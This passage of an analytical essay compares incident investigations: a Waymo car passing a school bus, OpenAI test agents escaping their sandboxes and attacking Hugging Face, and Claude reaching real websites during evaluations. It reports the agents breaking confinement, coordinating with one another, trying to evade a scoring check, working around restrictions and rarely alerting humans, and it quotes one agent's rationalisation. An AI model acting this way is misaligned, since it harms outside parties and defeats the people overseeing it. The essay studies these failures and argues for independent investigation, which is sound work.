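NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January in which an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus before any other vehicle did. The car then sent a query to a remote helper in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The helper answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt, so the incident did not affect Waymo's crash rate.

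This case is difficult for both safety engineering and machine ethics. The car stopped and called a person, as a cautious safety engineer would want, but the person gave the wrong answer. A machine that understood why the law protects children near buses might have kept waiting, since a minute's delay does little harm and a mistake could kill a child. But such a machine would sometimes overrule its supervisors, and it would need to be right more often than they are. A fixed rule to wait while the stop arm is out would avoid that problem, as long as the car can detect the arm.

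The NTSB still listed all the Austin incidents as under investigation on 7 September 2026 and had not determined a probable cause. Its preliminary account explains one violation in detail but not why the others happened.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it applies to released products to measure the models' full ability. Some agents broke out of their sandboxes and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

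Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they gained access to some of Hugging Face's internal data and downloaded four private collections of its code.

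Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They still tried to get a passing score, and had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work. But they expected the scoring program to also check how they had obtained those answers, although OpenAI had not built that check into the test. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how to evade the check, using information that they hoped Hugging Face held.

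The researchers used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking access to the scoring program or information about it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as seeking to help other agents. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. It had received warnings:

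| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run but advise that stopping it is unnecessary |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with new restrictions |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
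| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes the incident public |

OpenAI therefore took about eight days from the start of the break-in to notice that something was wrong, three days after the victim had announced the intrusion. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

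The reasoning of these agents is unusually direct evidence about machine ethics because it shows how they acted when moral considerations conflicted with a goal. Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but Wijk and colleagues found that such doubts very rarely restrained them. One agent wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

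One exception was an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, but continued the attack in other ways. A third asked the group whether it might email a researcher to request access to some data, and a fourth vetoed this as manipulative, although the group was already using computers it had broken into. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

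Yampolskiy and Fox objected that a machine's moral answers do not show how it will act, and here hundreds of agents acted against judgements that many of them had made themselves. A machine ethicist can reply that most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and that moral competence means acting on a judgement as well as forming one. The reply is fair, but if competence includes action, testers cannot establish it by reading a model's opinions.

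Confinement also failed in this incident. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents but found that they had got round its controls. It added new restrictions and resumed testing, and the agents escaped again within days. A clear instruction to report an impossible task and stop might have removed much of the motive for cheating, but nobody has tested this on these models.

### Real targets in Anthropic's tests

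OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. According to Fortune (2026), the company checked 141,006 test runs in which internet access had been possible and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet. A larger search later found a fourth. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner.

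Here the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, so the agents got online without setting out to escape. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs. SecurityWeek reports that in the fourth incident, the model treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise in 87 per cent of its reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to somebody else in only 1 per cent. When asked afterwards, the model consistently said that it had believed its actions were authorised.

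Claude mistook real systems for a test, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will recognise when it is being tested.

Moral judgement could help if it made the model consider that it might be wrong about whether a target is simulated. Stopping loses a few points on a test if the target is simulated, but carrying on may harm a stranger if it is real. However, a model that stopped whenever it had this doubt would be useless in a test of its hacking ability. The testers are much better placed to guarantee that the targets are simulated, and they failed to do so.

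*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, covers a wider range of cases. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

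Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A safety engineer would probably approve of this restriction. However, people use Claude on the live internet, so tests that exclude it will resemble that use less closely. Developers could build convincing copies of websites instead, but a model that recognised them as copies might behave differently.

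The controlled environments at OpenAI and Anthropic contained, by accident or design, a way to reach people outside the test. Hugging Face had not agreed to be a target and did not know it was one. Uber's test in Tempe took place on a public road from the start, and Uber relied mainly on a single operator to respond in an emergency but rarely checked whether the operator was paying attention. A test that can do this kind of damage needs its own hazard analysis, covering what happens if the machine fails and if nobody is watching.

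### Sorting the failures

Most of the cases have more than one cause, so they appear in more than one column.

| Case | Situation not foreseen | Foreseen but wrongly specified | Wrongly perceived | Test environment not isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | – | No provision for crossing away from a crosswalk, and delayed braking | Woman labelled a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Test on a public road |
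| Cruise, San Francisco | Probably: another driver throws a person under the car | – | Accident mistaken for a side impact | – |
| Waymo, school buses | – | Probably: cars failed to remain stopped | Remote helper did not recognise the bus's signals | – |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Cooperation among hundreds of agents | Impossible tasks with no accepted way to give up | Agents expected a check that did not exist | Agents reached the internet |
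| Anthropic, cybersecurity tests | – | – | Real systems mistaken for simulated ones | Configuration error |
| Anthropic, October report | – | – | – | Live access to real websites |

The column for unforeseen situations has the fewest entries. The argument from unpredictability concerns situations nobody imagined, but Uber's trainers had imagined a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and Texas had a law about school buses. In these cases, the software lacked knowledge that people already had, or the machine or its human helper failed to recognise the situation. Hindsight exaggerates this pattern, because almost any accident looks foreseeable once someone has described it.

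Five of the six rows include errors of perception. These errors limit what moral judgement can contribute, since a machine that mistakes a woman for a vehicle will weigh the wrong consequences. They are just as much a problem for rules, which will give the wrong response if the machine applies them to the wrong situation.

The four columns also omit cases in which an agent recognised a correct limit and violated it, which happened at both AI companies. Many of OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was out of bounds and attacked it anyway, and Claude often worked around restrictions that it had encountered. The developers needed either models that respect limits or barriers that hold when a model does not, and better foresight would not have helped.

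### Rates, successful tests and alternative designs

None of these reports gives the rate at which a type of machine fails. Austin's 23 violations could mean that Waymo's cars passed one stopped bus in 100 or one in 10,000, depending on how many they encountered. At OpenAI, tens of thousands of agents took part in the runs, but Wijk and colleagues analysed only those that had used the message board. The high proportion of these that joined the attack is weak evidence of how the rest behaved.

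Unusually, Anthropic's first review reports how many runs it covered. It found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, but this rate is hard to interpret. The incidents all came from one partner's tests, so they were not independent, and one incident could include several runs. The rate also combines the probability that the testers would leave a connection open with the probability that the model would then do something harmful with it. A model that attacked every real system it could reach would still have a low rate if the testers rarely left a connection open.

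Investigators also do not see the failures that testing prevented. Suppose a developer's software has 1,000 serious faults, and tests find 990 of them. The public will learn only about some of the other ten, and the accident reports will make the tests look useless. Reports on a developer whose tests found only half the faults might look much the same, particularly if its machines were not yet in wide use.

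Investigators can sometimes test by experiment whether another design would have done better. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the Tempe crash with its own emergency braking system working. The car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, staged the crash with a dummy on a closed track, the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. Together, these results are good evidence that leaving the emergency braking system on would have helped in this crash.

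Uber's evidence about its revised software is weaker. The company enabled the software to predict that pedestrians might cross anywhere and to retain an object's past positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay. In a simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. But Uber's engineers had changed the software with that crash in mind, so the result does not show how it would handle a different one. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles an hour, compared with 45 before. Nobody has run a comparable experiment with a car that has moral judgement.

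The reports also differ in how independent they are. The NTSB is a public agency with no stake in the companies it investigates. Cruise hired a law firm whose clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and Stanford CIS noted that the firm's report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise had at first told some regulators that its car stopped after hitting the woman, without mentioning that the car then dragged her.

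METR and Redwood fell in between. They took no payment from OpenAI and had access to more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted AI companies to allow the kind of access that the NTSB has.

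METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If the logs also recorded the number of runs and which attempts the safeguards stopped, researchers could calculate failure rates and compare models or safeguards.
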